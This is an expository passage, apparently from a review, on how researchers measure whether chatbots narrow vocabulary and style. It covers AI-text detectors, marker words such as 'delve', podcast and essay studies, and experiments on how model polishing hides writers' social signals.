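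The game also suggests that refusing to use a chatbot offers limited protection. A writer who values being distinct is worse off when others conform, because there is less variety to stand out from. This holds when writers' departures from the chatbot's style are unrelated, but it can fail when they are similar. If two novelists have the same unusual style and one starts to write more like a chatbot, the other becomes more distinctive. The calculation counts only the writers' welfare. If readers value variety too, writers conform even further beyond what is best for everyone.

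### Choosing measures for a shared model

Measures based only on text are the easiest to transfer. Total diversity requires no groups and no record of who talks to whom, and it can detect the whole population moving towards the same words. The average divergence between individuals also requires neither, but it would also fall if people merely picked up one another's words. In *Language bubbles in online social networks*, low completeness, meaning an unusual vocabulary, was associated with isolation. Among people who share a chatbot, rising completeness could indicate conformity.

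Measures that compare communities still work if the researcher can find suitable groups. Region, class, first language and political party are plausible choices, because each is associated with differences in language that a chatbot might erode. Researchers should define the groups by something other than their current words, because clustering people by their language afresh each year might find only the divisions that remained and miss those that had disappeared. First language and the region where someone grew up are especially useful because a chatbot cannot change them. People may change their political views after talking to a chatbot, so it is better to record their party before they start.

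Measures of network structure are of little use here. Li and Chen, in *Who Talks to Whom*, used communities and random walks to study echo chambers on Bluesky, Mastodon and Truth Social, but they had records of users' replies to one another. If every user's only link is to the chatbot, the network's highest possible modularity is zero, whether the users all agree or all disagree. Even in real social networks, the type of tie matters. Impiccichè and Viviani found that random-walk measures worked well for Twitter retweets but not for Twitter mentions or Reddit comments. Such measures are unlikely to work better on invented ties between people who have never interacted.

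| Measure | Use with a shared model | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Total diversity | Carries over | Needs a baseline from before people used the chatbot |
| Average divergence between individuals | Carries over | Can fall when people only exchange words, and rise when some conform more than others |
| Variety within one person's text | Carries over | Can rise while the population narrows |
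| Completeness | Carries over | A rise may be a sign of conformity |
| Variation in meaning within a group | Carries over | The whole population can serve as the group |
| Divergence between communities | Needs new groups | A fall may mean exchange or homogenisation, so total diversity is needed too |
| Leave-out estimator and classifier accuracy | Needs new groups | Both should fall towards chance if the groups converge |
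| Log-odds ratios for single words | Needs new groups | Show whose words are disappearing |
| Differences in what a word means to each group | Needs new groups | Differences in topic can look like differences in meaning |
| Correlation between network distance and vocabulary | Loses its meaning | All users are one step from the chatbot |
| Modularity and random-walk controversy | Loses its meaning | Users have no ties to one another |
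| Correlation between a user's leaning and the neighbours' average | Loses its meaning | Users have no neighbours |
| Echo Chamber Score | Loses its meaning | Needs a network, and does not change if all distances shrink equally |

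## Telling AI-written text from changes in people's own language

Suppose "collision" becomes twice as common on a cycling forum. Some members may be posting text that a chatbot wrote. Others may write their own posts and ask a chatbot to polish them. Others may have seen "collision" so often in a chatbot's answers that they now use it when writing unaided. The measures described so far use only the words in the posts, so they can't distinguish these cases. Members' own language has changed only in the last case, and only that change would remain if they stopped using the chatbot.

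Until recently, linguists could assume that a person had written any text they studied. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) argue in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* that they no longer can, which is a serious problem for a field that relies heavily on written text. Chatbot use also varies with discipline and first language, so a shift in vocabulary can partly reflect a change in who is writing, as *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* notes.

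### What a detector can estimate

A detector is a program that looks for statistical differences between human and AI text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. It gave each page a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and they counted 0.2 or more as a sign of AI authorship. In July 2026, 10% of pages reached that score. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% did.

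The higher figure is less certain. Pew Research Center reports that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and that these pages are not a random subset of the web. However, Dolezal and colleagues also estimated 35% for newly published websites, using different data.

Neither figure separates text that a model wrote from text that it edited. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides the scores of what appears to be the same detector into three zones: human below 0.16, edited from there to 0.63, and generated above that. Nearly all of the edited zone therefore lies above Pew's cut-off of 0.2. As the study's title suggests, editing is harder to recognise than generation from general features of style, but individual words can still reveal it. "Notably" was 27 times as common in edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was 21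 times as common.

The detector Open Pangram flagged as AI-written about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, almost all of which were presumably written by people. This error has little effect on the overall figure. If the detector finds every AI-written page and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the true share of AI-written pages in July 2026 was 9.1%. If it also misses one AI-written page in five, the true share was 11.4%.

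False alarms matter more where AI text is rare. In early 2026, the detector flagged 1.03% of university (.edu) pages, but it had already flagged about 0.5% of them in 2021 and 2022. Perhaps half of the pages flagged in 2026 are therefore false alarms. The figure for US government (.gov) pages, 0.76%, is based on about five flagged pages.

To check the results, Pew ran a second, commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. But most pages look human to both detectors, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

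κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Pew reports a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement, which implies that the detectors would agree on about 90% of pages by chance. If they flagged equal numbers of pages, each flagged about 5.4% of all pages, and both flagged only 3.4%. They therefore disagreed about more than half of the pages that at least one flagged. Their overall percentages were reasonably close, so detectors seem suitable for tracking a trend but not for classifying individual pages.

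Researchers therefore cannot study unaided language by discarding the flagged pages and analysing the rest. The remaining pages would include AI text that the detector missed, and they would leave out some of the people who had started to write like a chatbot on their own, whom the researchers want to find. If such people became common, the false alarm rate would rise above 1%, and nobody could measure the rise without knowing which recent texts were written with AI.

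### Counting marker words

A marker word is one that a model uses much more often than people did before the model existed. Counting marker words can show how much of a collection a model wrote or edited, without having to classify any single text. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which Kobak and colleagues analysed over 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that hundreds of style-related words became sharply more common in 2023 and 2024.

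Suppose 1% of abstracts would contain "delve" if the earlier trend had continued, but 4% do. If chatbots account for the whole increase, they processed at least 3% of abstracts, and probably more, because many processed abstracts won't contain "delve". This lower bound is valid only if people's own language has not changed. If some authors picked up the word and now use it unaided, the share that chatbots processed could be below 3%.

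Comparisons with rewritten text have the same weakness. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* also describes work by Mak and Walasek on 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. When GPT rewrote reports written before ChatGPT's release, the rewrites showed several of the changes seen in later reports. This similarity makes it likely that chatbots were involved, but a student who had learned to write like GPT would produce the same changes.

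*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) extends the evidence beyond English. It compared GPT-4.1's continuations of texts with matched human text to find the words the model overuses in each language. These words became more common in news writing, while matched baseline words did not. The study cannot determine whether journalists wrote the words themselves or their software generated them.

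Marker words also go out of date. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" became less common in abstracts of scientific preprints soon after people pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused it. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but fewer people notice, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that researchers began to choose among the chatbot's suggestions or edit them.

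The models' word choices changed as well. Yakura and colleagues asked successive OpenAI models to revise the same kind of abstracts. Revision by GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380, compared with 100 for GPT-4-turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which removes the word more often than it adds it. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that most of the models it tested strongly favour "furthermore", but GPT-5 Nano does not.

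A fixed list of words and phrases typical of AI can become misleading, as Pew's data show. Bestvater and colleagues counted uses of 27 such words and phrases, including "delve", "tapestry" and "crucial".

| Half-year starting | Listed words per 10,000 words | Em dashes per 10,000 words | .com pages with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 1.6% |
| July 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 2.8% |
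| January 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 3.8% |
| July 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 4.7% |
| January 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 5.5% |
| July 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 6.6% |
| January 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 9.4% |

In the last step, the listed words became 8% less common while the share of .com pages with signs of AI rose by two fifths. The columns cover different pages, because the word counts include only pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Even so, researchers might conclude that AI writing had peaked if they counted only the listed words, or that its growth was speeding up if they counted only em dashes.

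Bestvater suggested in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) that people may be changing their writing to set it apart from AI text. Newer models that write differently could produce the same pattern. The table can't distinguish these explanations because it mixes human and AI pages.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting date. Bestvater and colleagues report that use of the listed words has more than doubled since 2023, but most of that rise came in the first half-year, and the increase since the second half of 2023 is only 21%. The earliest figure probably comes from few pages, because little of the web in early 2023 could have been published after ChatGPT's release.

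### A new style on GitHub

An alternative to a fixed list is to group texts by vocabulary and see which groups grow. The programmer Louis Abraham did this with the written descriptions of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The analysis sorted the descriptions into eight groups without looking for particular words chosen in advance. One group grew from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026 (Abraham, quoted in Gruber, 2026).

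Gruber attributes this style to Anthropic's Claude. Its typical phrases include "load-bearing" and "gated on", but the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* points out that these come from existing technical fields. A programmer who writes "load-bearing" may therefore never have used Claude. The speed of the change is better evidence, because it seems unlikely that so many programmers would have changed their own habits in 18 months. Most of the growth is probably text that coding tools wrote. The grouping can't confirm who wrote a description, because it reflects only how the description reads.

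As the new style spreads, it increases variety until it is as common as each of the others, then reduces variety. Suppose the other seven styles always share the remaining descriptions equally. The effective number of styles is then 7.3 when the new style has a 1% share, rises to 8 at 12.5%, and falls to 5.8 at 45%.

Watermarks could make it easier to distinguish AI-written text from the writing of people who have picked up AI's habits. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and someone who had picked up the phrase "load-bearing" from AI should not reproduce that pattern. According to Gruber, Anthropic says it will use Google's watermarking scheme, SynthID-Text. But Google acknowledges in its paper that the scheme makes different answers to the same prompt somewhat more alike, so using it to improve detection could slightly reduce the variety of AI text.

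### Looking for unaided language in speech

People in a live conversation usually can't paste in a chatbot's words, so speech is a better source of unaided language. Prepared talks are less useful because a chatbot may have written the script. Anderson and colleagues therefore collected 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts about science and technology. The episodes contain 22 million words, about half from before 2022 and half from after.

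They looked for 34 words that had become much more common in writing after ChatGPT's release, and 20 of these occurred in the podcasts. Fourteen of the 20 became more common, five of them significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but this change was not significant on its own. The weighted average increase across the 20 words was about 23%. Synonyms such as "explore" and "investigate" showed no clear change overall.

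That average gives rare words nearly as much influence as common ones. The combined frequency of the 20 words rose only from 214 to 223 per million, or 4%, which a listener would hardly notice.

The mix of podcasts also changed. Lex Fridman's show supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so part of the increase could reflect how Fridman and his guests talk. Anderson and colleagues do not settle on a cause. With only two periods to compare, they could not tell whether the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT.

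### ChatGPT's favourite words on podcasts

Yakura and colleagues address several of these problems. They chose which words to track by how language models use them, not by which words had already become more common in human writing. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo to polish, improve or rephrase thousands of scientific abstracts. Each word's "GPT score" compares the share of revised abstracts that contain it with the share of original abstracts that do, as a log-odds ratio.

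If revision raises the share of abstracts containing a word from 1% to 20%, that word scores 3.2. "Delve" scored above 4, which means that revision multiplied its odds of appearing by more than 50. Nobody knows how often people use each model or prompt, so the researchers recalculated the scores under 1,000 random mixtures of models and prompts and took the median.

They then collected 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. To remove monologues, they required at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice. They also trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio. They trained it on 399 episodes that three people had rated by counting hesitations, repetitions and fillers such as "um", which are rarer when someone reads aloud. These filters left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. They used a language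 model to check the meanings of target words, so that mentions of Taylor Swift did not count as uses of "swift".

The classifier was correct about 90% of the time. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted, the scripted ones would need to contain "delve" 5.4 times as often as expected to account for the whole rise described below. That is a large multiple, but ChatGPT used the word so heavily that scripted episodes the classifier missed could explain part of the rise. A guest who prepared with a chatbot could also repeat its phrases without reading from a script.

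The next step was to estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT. The researchers used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected cases that together behaved like the affected one before the event. Here the cases are words:

1. Exclude the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because a speaker who says "delve" may be replacing one of them.
2. Keep only words that the GPT models neither favour nor avoid.
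3. From these, take the 100 words whose use followed the most similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
4. Find the weights that make the mix follow the earlier path of "delve" as closely as possible.
5. Continue the same mix after the release, and compare it with the actual use of "delve".

The largest weights went to "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%) and "convey" (16%). These words have little connection in meaning to "delve", but the method only requires that their use had been following the same trend.

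To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 100 other words. After the release, none diverged from its own synthetic control as much as "delve" did, relative to how far the word and its control had differed before. This gives a p-value of about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 comparisons.

| Podcasts | "Delve" 13–18 months after release | 95% interval | November 2025 to April 2026 | 95% interval |
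|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% | −15% | −35% to +8% |
| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% | −11% | −40% to +31% |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% | −30% | −50% to +3% |
| All topics | +9% | −15% to +32% | −35% | −57% to −7% |
| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% | −38% | −68% to +13% |

Each figure is the share of episodes containing the word minus the share in the synthetic control. The rise is clear for science and technology, borderline for business, and too small to distinguish from chance in the sample of all topics. The later fall below the expected level is clear only in the sample of all topics, and that finding depends on the synthetic control remaining accurate more than three years after the release.

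Of the 36 words in the top 1% of GPT scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. The other eight became less common, two of them by a credible amount. The average increase was more than twice what randomly reassigned scores would be likely to produce, and it hardly changed when "delve" was excluded. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no such increase.

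The typical effect was fairly small. The average slope implies that these words were about 11% above their expected level after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report a median peak of about 50%, but that figure uses each word's highest point, so it overstates the usual level.

The GPT scores are important because many words become more or less common for other reasons. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" became less common over the same period, while "GPU" and "Python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew. A search for the words whose use had changed most would have found these along with "delve".

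Yakura and colleagues list several limitations. The podcasts are all in English, and their hosts and guests chose to speak in public, so they may not talk like other people. The main analysis covers the 18 months when OpenAI's models dominated the market. Since then, people have started using a wider range of models, which makes it harder to attribute a change to any one of them. ChatGPT may also have affected the words in the synthetic control. The estimate for "delve" is too low if ChatGPT made those words more common, and too high if it made them less common.

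The podcast study also cannot show how speakers picked up the words, which may have come from chatbots, AI-written articles or colleagues. Some speakers may even have been joking about "delve", since its overuse became widely known during the 13th to 18th months (December 2023 to May 2024).

### Picking up a chatbot's synonyms

Yakura and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people to test whether a chatbot alone can change someone's word choice. Participants played 12 rounds of a game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each round, they saw six pictures, asked the chatbot about the one it had been shown, guessed which it was, and then described that picture aloud.

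The chatbot had secret instructions to use one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug" or "to fix" and "to repair". The researchers randomly chose which word it would use with each participant, so participants' earlier preferences cannot explain the results.

After the game, participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. They then described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, and finally chose between the two synonyms directly.

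| Stage | Chatbot's synonym | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% |
| Descriptions of new pictures after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |
| Direct choice between the two | 63% | 37% |

The percentages for the descriptions don't add up to 100 because people could use both words or neither. Only 15 participants (3%) noticed the chatbot's pattern of word choice.

This is strong evidence that people can pick up a chatbot's words without realising it, but weaker evidence of a lasting change, because the researchers told participants that the final descriptions would help a future player, which gave them a reason to keep using the game's vocabulary. The effect was smaller when people simply chose the word they preferred, at 63% against the 50% expected by chance.

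Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was mostly native English speakers recruited online, and that a single session can capture only an early sign of change. They also note that the effect is about as large as other studies have found between two people. A chatbot therefore need not be unusually persuasive to change how people talk, since its influence could come from having the same conversation with millions of them.

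### Why adoption is not the same as narrowing

Suppose that nine in ten people say "cup" and the rest say "mug", which gives an effective vocabulary of 1.38 words. They then use a chatbot that always says "mug", and their word choices shift to match those in the experiment, where people used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Counting only those two words, "mug" now has a 72% share, and the effective vocabulary has risen to 1.82. If the chatbot had favoured "cup" and raised that word's share to 95%, the effective vocabulary would have fallen to 1.22. People adopt the chatbot's word in both cases, but the population's vocabulary narrows only in the second.

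The experiment probably made the participants' language more varied as a group. Among those whose game included the pair "cup" and "mug", about half encountered each word, so together they would have used both about equally often. If everyone used the same model, they would all encounter the same word.

"Delve" was rare in speech before ChatGPT, so its rise could have made spoken vocabulary slightly more varied. Narrowing would be more likely if people also stopped using the words that ChatGPT avoids, but Yakura and colleagues found no sign of this. For the 1% of words that ChatGPT avoids most (those with the lowest "GPT scores"), the average change in use was close to zero and well within the range expected by chance.

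This does not rule out small losses. A word's share can rise only if the shares of other words fall, but those falls may be too small to detect. In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, "delve" gained 1.4 uses per million words. If all of those uses replaced a single word that people had used 100 times per million, that word would have become only 1.4% less common. Neither study measured the total diversity of the language in its podcasts, so neither can show whether vocabulary narrowed overall.

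The later fall in the use of "delve" is also hard to interpret. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it sounded like AI, and that OpenAI's changes to its models also contributed. If people only stopped hearing "delve" from chatbots, its use might return to the earlier level. A fall below that level points more towards avoidance, but the researchers did not test this directly. Avoidance would also be an effect of chatbots on people's language, and it could narrow vocabulary if everyone avoided the same words. A study that looked only for increases would miss this effect.

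Researchers can partly solve the problem of outdated word lists by having each new model revise texts written before ChatGPT and building a new list from the revisions. They should also keep tracking the old words. On science and technology podcasts, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels after "delve" had fallen back, so a list containing only "delve" would have missed the lasting change.

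## Testing whether chatbots reduced diversity across a population

Some researchers have tested for narrowing with experiments that compare what people write with and without a model's help. Others have compared what a population wrote before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Experiments identify the cause more clearly, but they involve few people and short sessions. Population studies cover hundreds of thousands of texts, but much else changed in those years.

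### Essays written with a model's suggestions

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) reported one of the first such experiments. They hired 38 experienced writers, who wrote 300 short essays on ten questions, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from each model, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

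The researchers reduced each essay to a list of key points and measured how much the wording of these points overlapped between essays on the same question. They also counted repeated phrases across each set of 100 essays.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Five-word sequences that repeat an earlier one | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
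| Distinct words as a share of all words | 11.9% | 11.6% | 11.5% |

Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped with each other significantly more than essays written without AI, while the small increase with GPT-3 could be due to chance. The range of single words hardly changed, so a study that counted only single words could have missed most of the effect. InstructGPT's suggestions were also more alike than GPT-3's, which supports Trott's argument that training on human feedback makes a model's output less varied. Results for one model may therefore not apply to another.

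Because the software recorded every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could separate what the writers typed from what the model supplied. The extra repetition came from the model's text. The writers' own text repeated phrases no more than when they worked alone. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can narrow AI-assisted text. It is weak evidence that unaided language stays the same, because each essay took only about 15 minutes and a count of five-word phrases could easily miss a preference for one synonym over another, which Yakura's team found people picking up.

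### The gap between Indian and American writers

A model can also shrink the differences between groups. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. All wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 65 of them to receive suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. On average, the model supplied 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the Americans'.

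The researchers turned each essay into an embedding and compared pairs of essays by cosine similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

Similarity between essays rose more across the two countries (0.44 standard deviations) than within India (0.26) or the United States (0.33), which suggests that the gap between the groups shrank. The rise across countries wouldn't show this on its own, because all the essays could have become more alike to the same degree, leaving the two groups as distinct as before. A classifier's accuracy at identifying a writer's country also fell, from 90.6% to 83.5%.

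The emails are especially informative because they do not mention foods or festivals that would reveal the writer's group. Accuracy in identifying that group fell from 82.9% to 60%, compared with 55% for always guessing the larger group. The model therefore seems to have removed most of the difference in how the two groups ask for leave, although this result comes from just 118 emails.

Agarwal and colleagues probably overstate the statistical certainty of the rise in similarity scores from 0.48 to 0.54. Their test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but one unusual writer affects every pair that includes one of that writer's essays. A shuffled-label test like those described earlier, which randomly reassigns people to the two conditions, would have avoided this problem.

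To find out which group's writing had shifted, the researchers compared essays written with the model's suggestions with essays written without them in the other country. Suggestions brought Indian writers 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided Americans, and American writers 0.12 closer to unaided Indians. Both effects are small, but the larger shift towards American writing is consistent with what the model suggested. When participants began to write about a favourite food, its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and for a favourite festival it was always Christmas.

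Indian writers' essays also contained a smaller share of distinct words than the Americans' did, but suggestions made the Indian essays' vocabulary more varied and eliminated the difference. Measuring only vocabulary within essays would have shown an improvement, even though essays about Diwali lost details such as the worship of the goddess Laxmi and more often described gifts and family gatherings in general terms.

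As in the earlier experiment, much of this change came from text that the model wrote. The experiment did not include a later round of writing without suggestions, so the gap may have reopened once participants stopped using them.

### Stories, local news and abstracts since 2018

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for a fall in diversity outside the laboratory. The study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covers 318,490 stories from a creative writing forum on Reddit, 379,583 articles from Patch (a network of local news sites in the United States), and 80,238 abstracts on computational linguistics and computer vision from the preprint site arXiv. All three collections begin in January 2018. The Patch collection ends in November 2023 and the other two end in November 2024.

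The researchers scored each text on five features of complexity. Four concern vocabulary: its entropy, the ratio of distinct words to all words, the number of words used only once, and the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, which tends to be greater in convoluted sentences. For each month, they calculated each feature's variance (the average squared distance from the mean) across texts, then averaged the five variances.

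This measure shows how much texts differ in complexity, regardless of which words they contain. A story about a dragon and a story about a divorce could have identical scores, and if every author began using the same opening line, the variance might not change. A fall in the variance therefore does not imply a fall in total diversity, or the reverse. Several of the features also depend on text length, so the variance could fall just because texts became more similar in length.

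The complexity features rose on average after ChatGPT's release, and only the variation between texts fell. This measure is also easy to misread, and Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, wrongly reports that greater use of language models continued to "reduce the complexity of language".

### Testing for a break at ChatGPT's release

To see whether the variance changed course when ChatGPT came out, Sourati and colleagues fitted this model to each collection:

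variance = constant + a × time + b × (1 after the release, 0 before) + c × (time since the release)

Here a is the trend before the release, b is any sudden jump, and c is the change in the trend afterwards. The model also allows for similarity between neighbouring months.

| | Earlier trend (a) | Sudden jump (b) | Change in trend (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 |
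| Patch news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |
| Abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 |

The trend turned downwards, or further downwards, in all three collections. The result for Patch is borderline (p = 0.049) and rests on only a year of data after the release.

The abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, their variance fell nearly three times as fast, at 0.0022 per unit of time compared with 0.0008 before. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have produced over a third of the later decline.

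The paper's discussion describes an immediate shock when ChatGPT was released as well as a lasting effect, but only Patch shows a significant sudden drop, and the estimated change on Reddit is a rise. The drop at Patch is also suspiciously fast for chatbots to have caused it, since few local reporters could have started using ChatGPT within weeks. A change in the site's contributors or editing seems at least as likely.

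In the second test, the researchers checked whether AI use predicts later changes in variance. They estimated the share of AI-written texts in each month with Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. They then applied a Granger test, which compares two forecasts of the variance. One uses only the variance in earlier months, and the other also uses the share of AI-written texts in those months. If the second forecast is better by more than chance would explain, researchers say that AI use "Granger-causes" the variance, which means only that AI use helps predict the variance.

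AI use helped for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and for Reddit (p = 0.002), but not for Patch (p = 0.114). The null result for Patch is weak evidence that there was no link. The test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it estimated about 41 coefficients from about 50 usable months and would probably have missed all but a very strong relationship. The Reddit test used the same 20 months of history and only slightly more data, so its result could be fragile too.

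The test also checks only whether AI use improves the forecast, not whether more AI use goes with less variance. In addition, ChatGPT did not exist for most of the months in the Reddit test, so nearly all the texts that Binoculars flagged in those months were presumably false alarms. The supposed share of AI text in those months therefore mainly reflects how predictable human writing was. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that predictability affects both series, but argue that one is a level and the other a variance. The two could still move together if, for example, a forum attracted more authors who write simply.

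### When AI-written texts stay in the sample

The researchers used the detector to estimate how common AI text was, but not to remove that text. Variance could therefore decline even if no human author changed their style.

Suppose that the complexity of human-written texts has a variance of 1, and that AI-written texts have the same average complexity but a variance of 0.5. If AI-written texts come to make up 20% of the sample, the overall variance falls to 0.9. But if AI-written texts are also more complex on average, by one standard deviation of the human texts, the overall variance rises to 1.06, because the gap between the two averages adds variance. The spread of AI text can therefore raise or lower a sample's variance, so a study needs to report human and AI texts separately, as far as a detector can tell them apart.

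Including AI texts in the sample is appropriate for measuring whether the text in circulation has become more uniform, but not for measuring whether people have changed.

### Rewriting old texts

The study's best-known figure, a fall in variance of 21% to 50%, comes from an experiment and does not describe the population. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite them. They used separate prompts for different kinds of revision, such as better grammar or a clearer style. Because each rewrite has an original for comparison, changes in authors, topics and moderation cannot explain the result.

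For two of the prompts, the paper gives results for each combination of model and collection. Variance fell significantly in 10 of these 12 results. It fell by about half when Llama rephrased Reddit stories, but rose by 23% when Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts, so rewriting does not always make texts more uniform. These percentages exaggerate the change because variance uses squared distances. A 50% fall in variance means that the typical distance from the average fell by 29%, and a 21% fall means that it fell by 11%.

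These figures are for a hypothetical case in which one model rewrites everything, so the actual decline in the population could be far smaller. The break test does not express that decline as a percentage.

The researchers also had models rewrite texts by people whose characteristics they knew, then tested how well classifiers trained on the original texts could predict those characteristics from the rewrites. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right. F1 fell by six points on average, a larger loss than it seems because random guessing could have achieved much of the original score.

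| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |

Rewriting removed about 40% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing for personality and party, and 85% for age. The errors were also skewed. For example, the classifiers labeled Republican members of Congress as Democrats more often than the reverse.

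### Whether the lost variety carried information

A classifier can fail on rewritten text because the clues are gone or because they have taken a new form that the classifier has not learned. Chen and Chen (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*. They also object more broadly to measuring variance, because it could fall by the same amount whether editing helps or hinders readers' understanding of the writer. Removing careless variation that says nothing about the writer may help readers, but they will understand less if the editor removes signs of anger or distress.

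Chen and Chen took messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness, irony and distress. They asked four freely available models to polish the messages, then trained other models to judge the writer's state from the text. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a neutral remark about how likely another incident was.

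Llama changed 36% of the words on average when it polished messages. The correlation between the automated judgements and human ratings of toxicity fell from 0.83 to 0.35. Retraining the judging model on polished messages raised the correlation only to 0.53, recovering 39% of the loss. The rest of the loss appears to reflect information that the polished text no longer contained. Irony, sentiment and topic were almost unchanged.

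As a control, the researchers translated messages into German and back, which changed 21% of the words but preserved 92% of the toxicity signal. The trend across all the conditions predicts a loss of about 20 percentage points for that much rewording, instead of the 8 they observed. The loss from polishing therefore seems to come mainly from removing what polishing is meant to remove, such as profanity, repeated punctuation and exclamation marks, and less from rewording in general.

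The researchers also simulated a moderator who ranks senders by how hostile they seem when half of them use Llama to polish their messages. The moderator correctly placed 73% of the most hostile senders in the top tenth if they had written unaided, but only 6% if they had used Llama. A community could appear calmer on average while its most hostile members became harder to find, though some recipients might still prefer the polite messages.

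The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-14B changed only 10% of the words and preserved at least 94% of every social signal, so polishing does not have to hide how a writer feels. All four polishing models were fairly small, and the study used programs, not people, to detect the signals. People who know the sender might recover more than a program can, or might not realise that anything was missing.

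### Marker words and null results in the news

The clearest null result so far comes from news writing. In *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared 33,020 articles from 2018 with 29,047 from 2024, drawn at random from a large collection of online news in 20 countries. They cut the later sample so that both samples contained about 9.4 million words after cleaning.

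Words typical of language models rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text, but none of three measures of lexical diversity fell. Two barely changed, and the third, MTLD, rose from 214 to 255. It also rose in the CHI papers. To see how much the measures vary by chance, the researchers split each year's articles in half and compared the halves. The first two measures changed by about as much as the halves differed, while MTLD rose by eight times as much.

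All three measures describe variety within an article, and Fitterer and colleagues themselves suspect that the measures are unsuitable for detecting a loss of variety across a large collection. The entropy of each year's pooled text would have been a more direct test, and easy to compare because the two samples were nearly equal in length. It would still have needed a correction for topic, since the news in 2024 was about different events.

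The same distinction could explain why *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* found a wider vocabulary while Sourati and colleagues found falling variance. The conference study attributes the small change in its measure of shared phrasing to authors adopting chatbots unevenly and editing the output, which could still be part of the reason.

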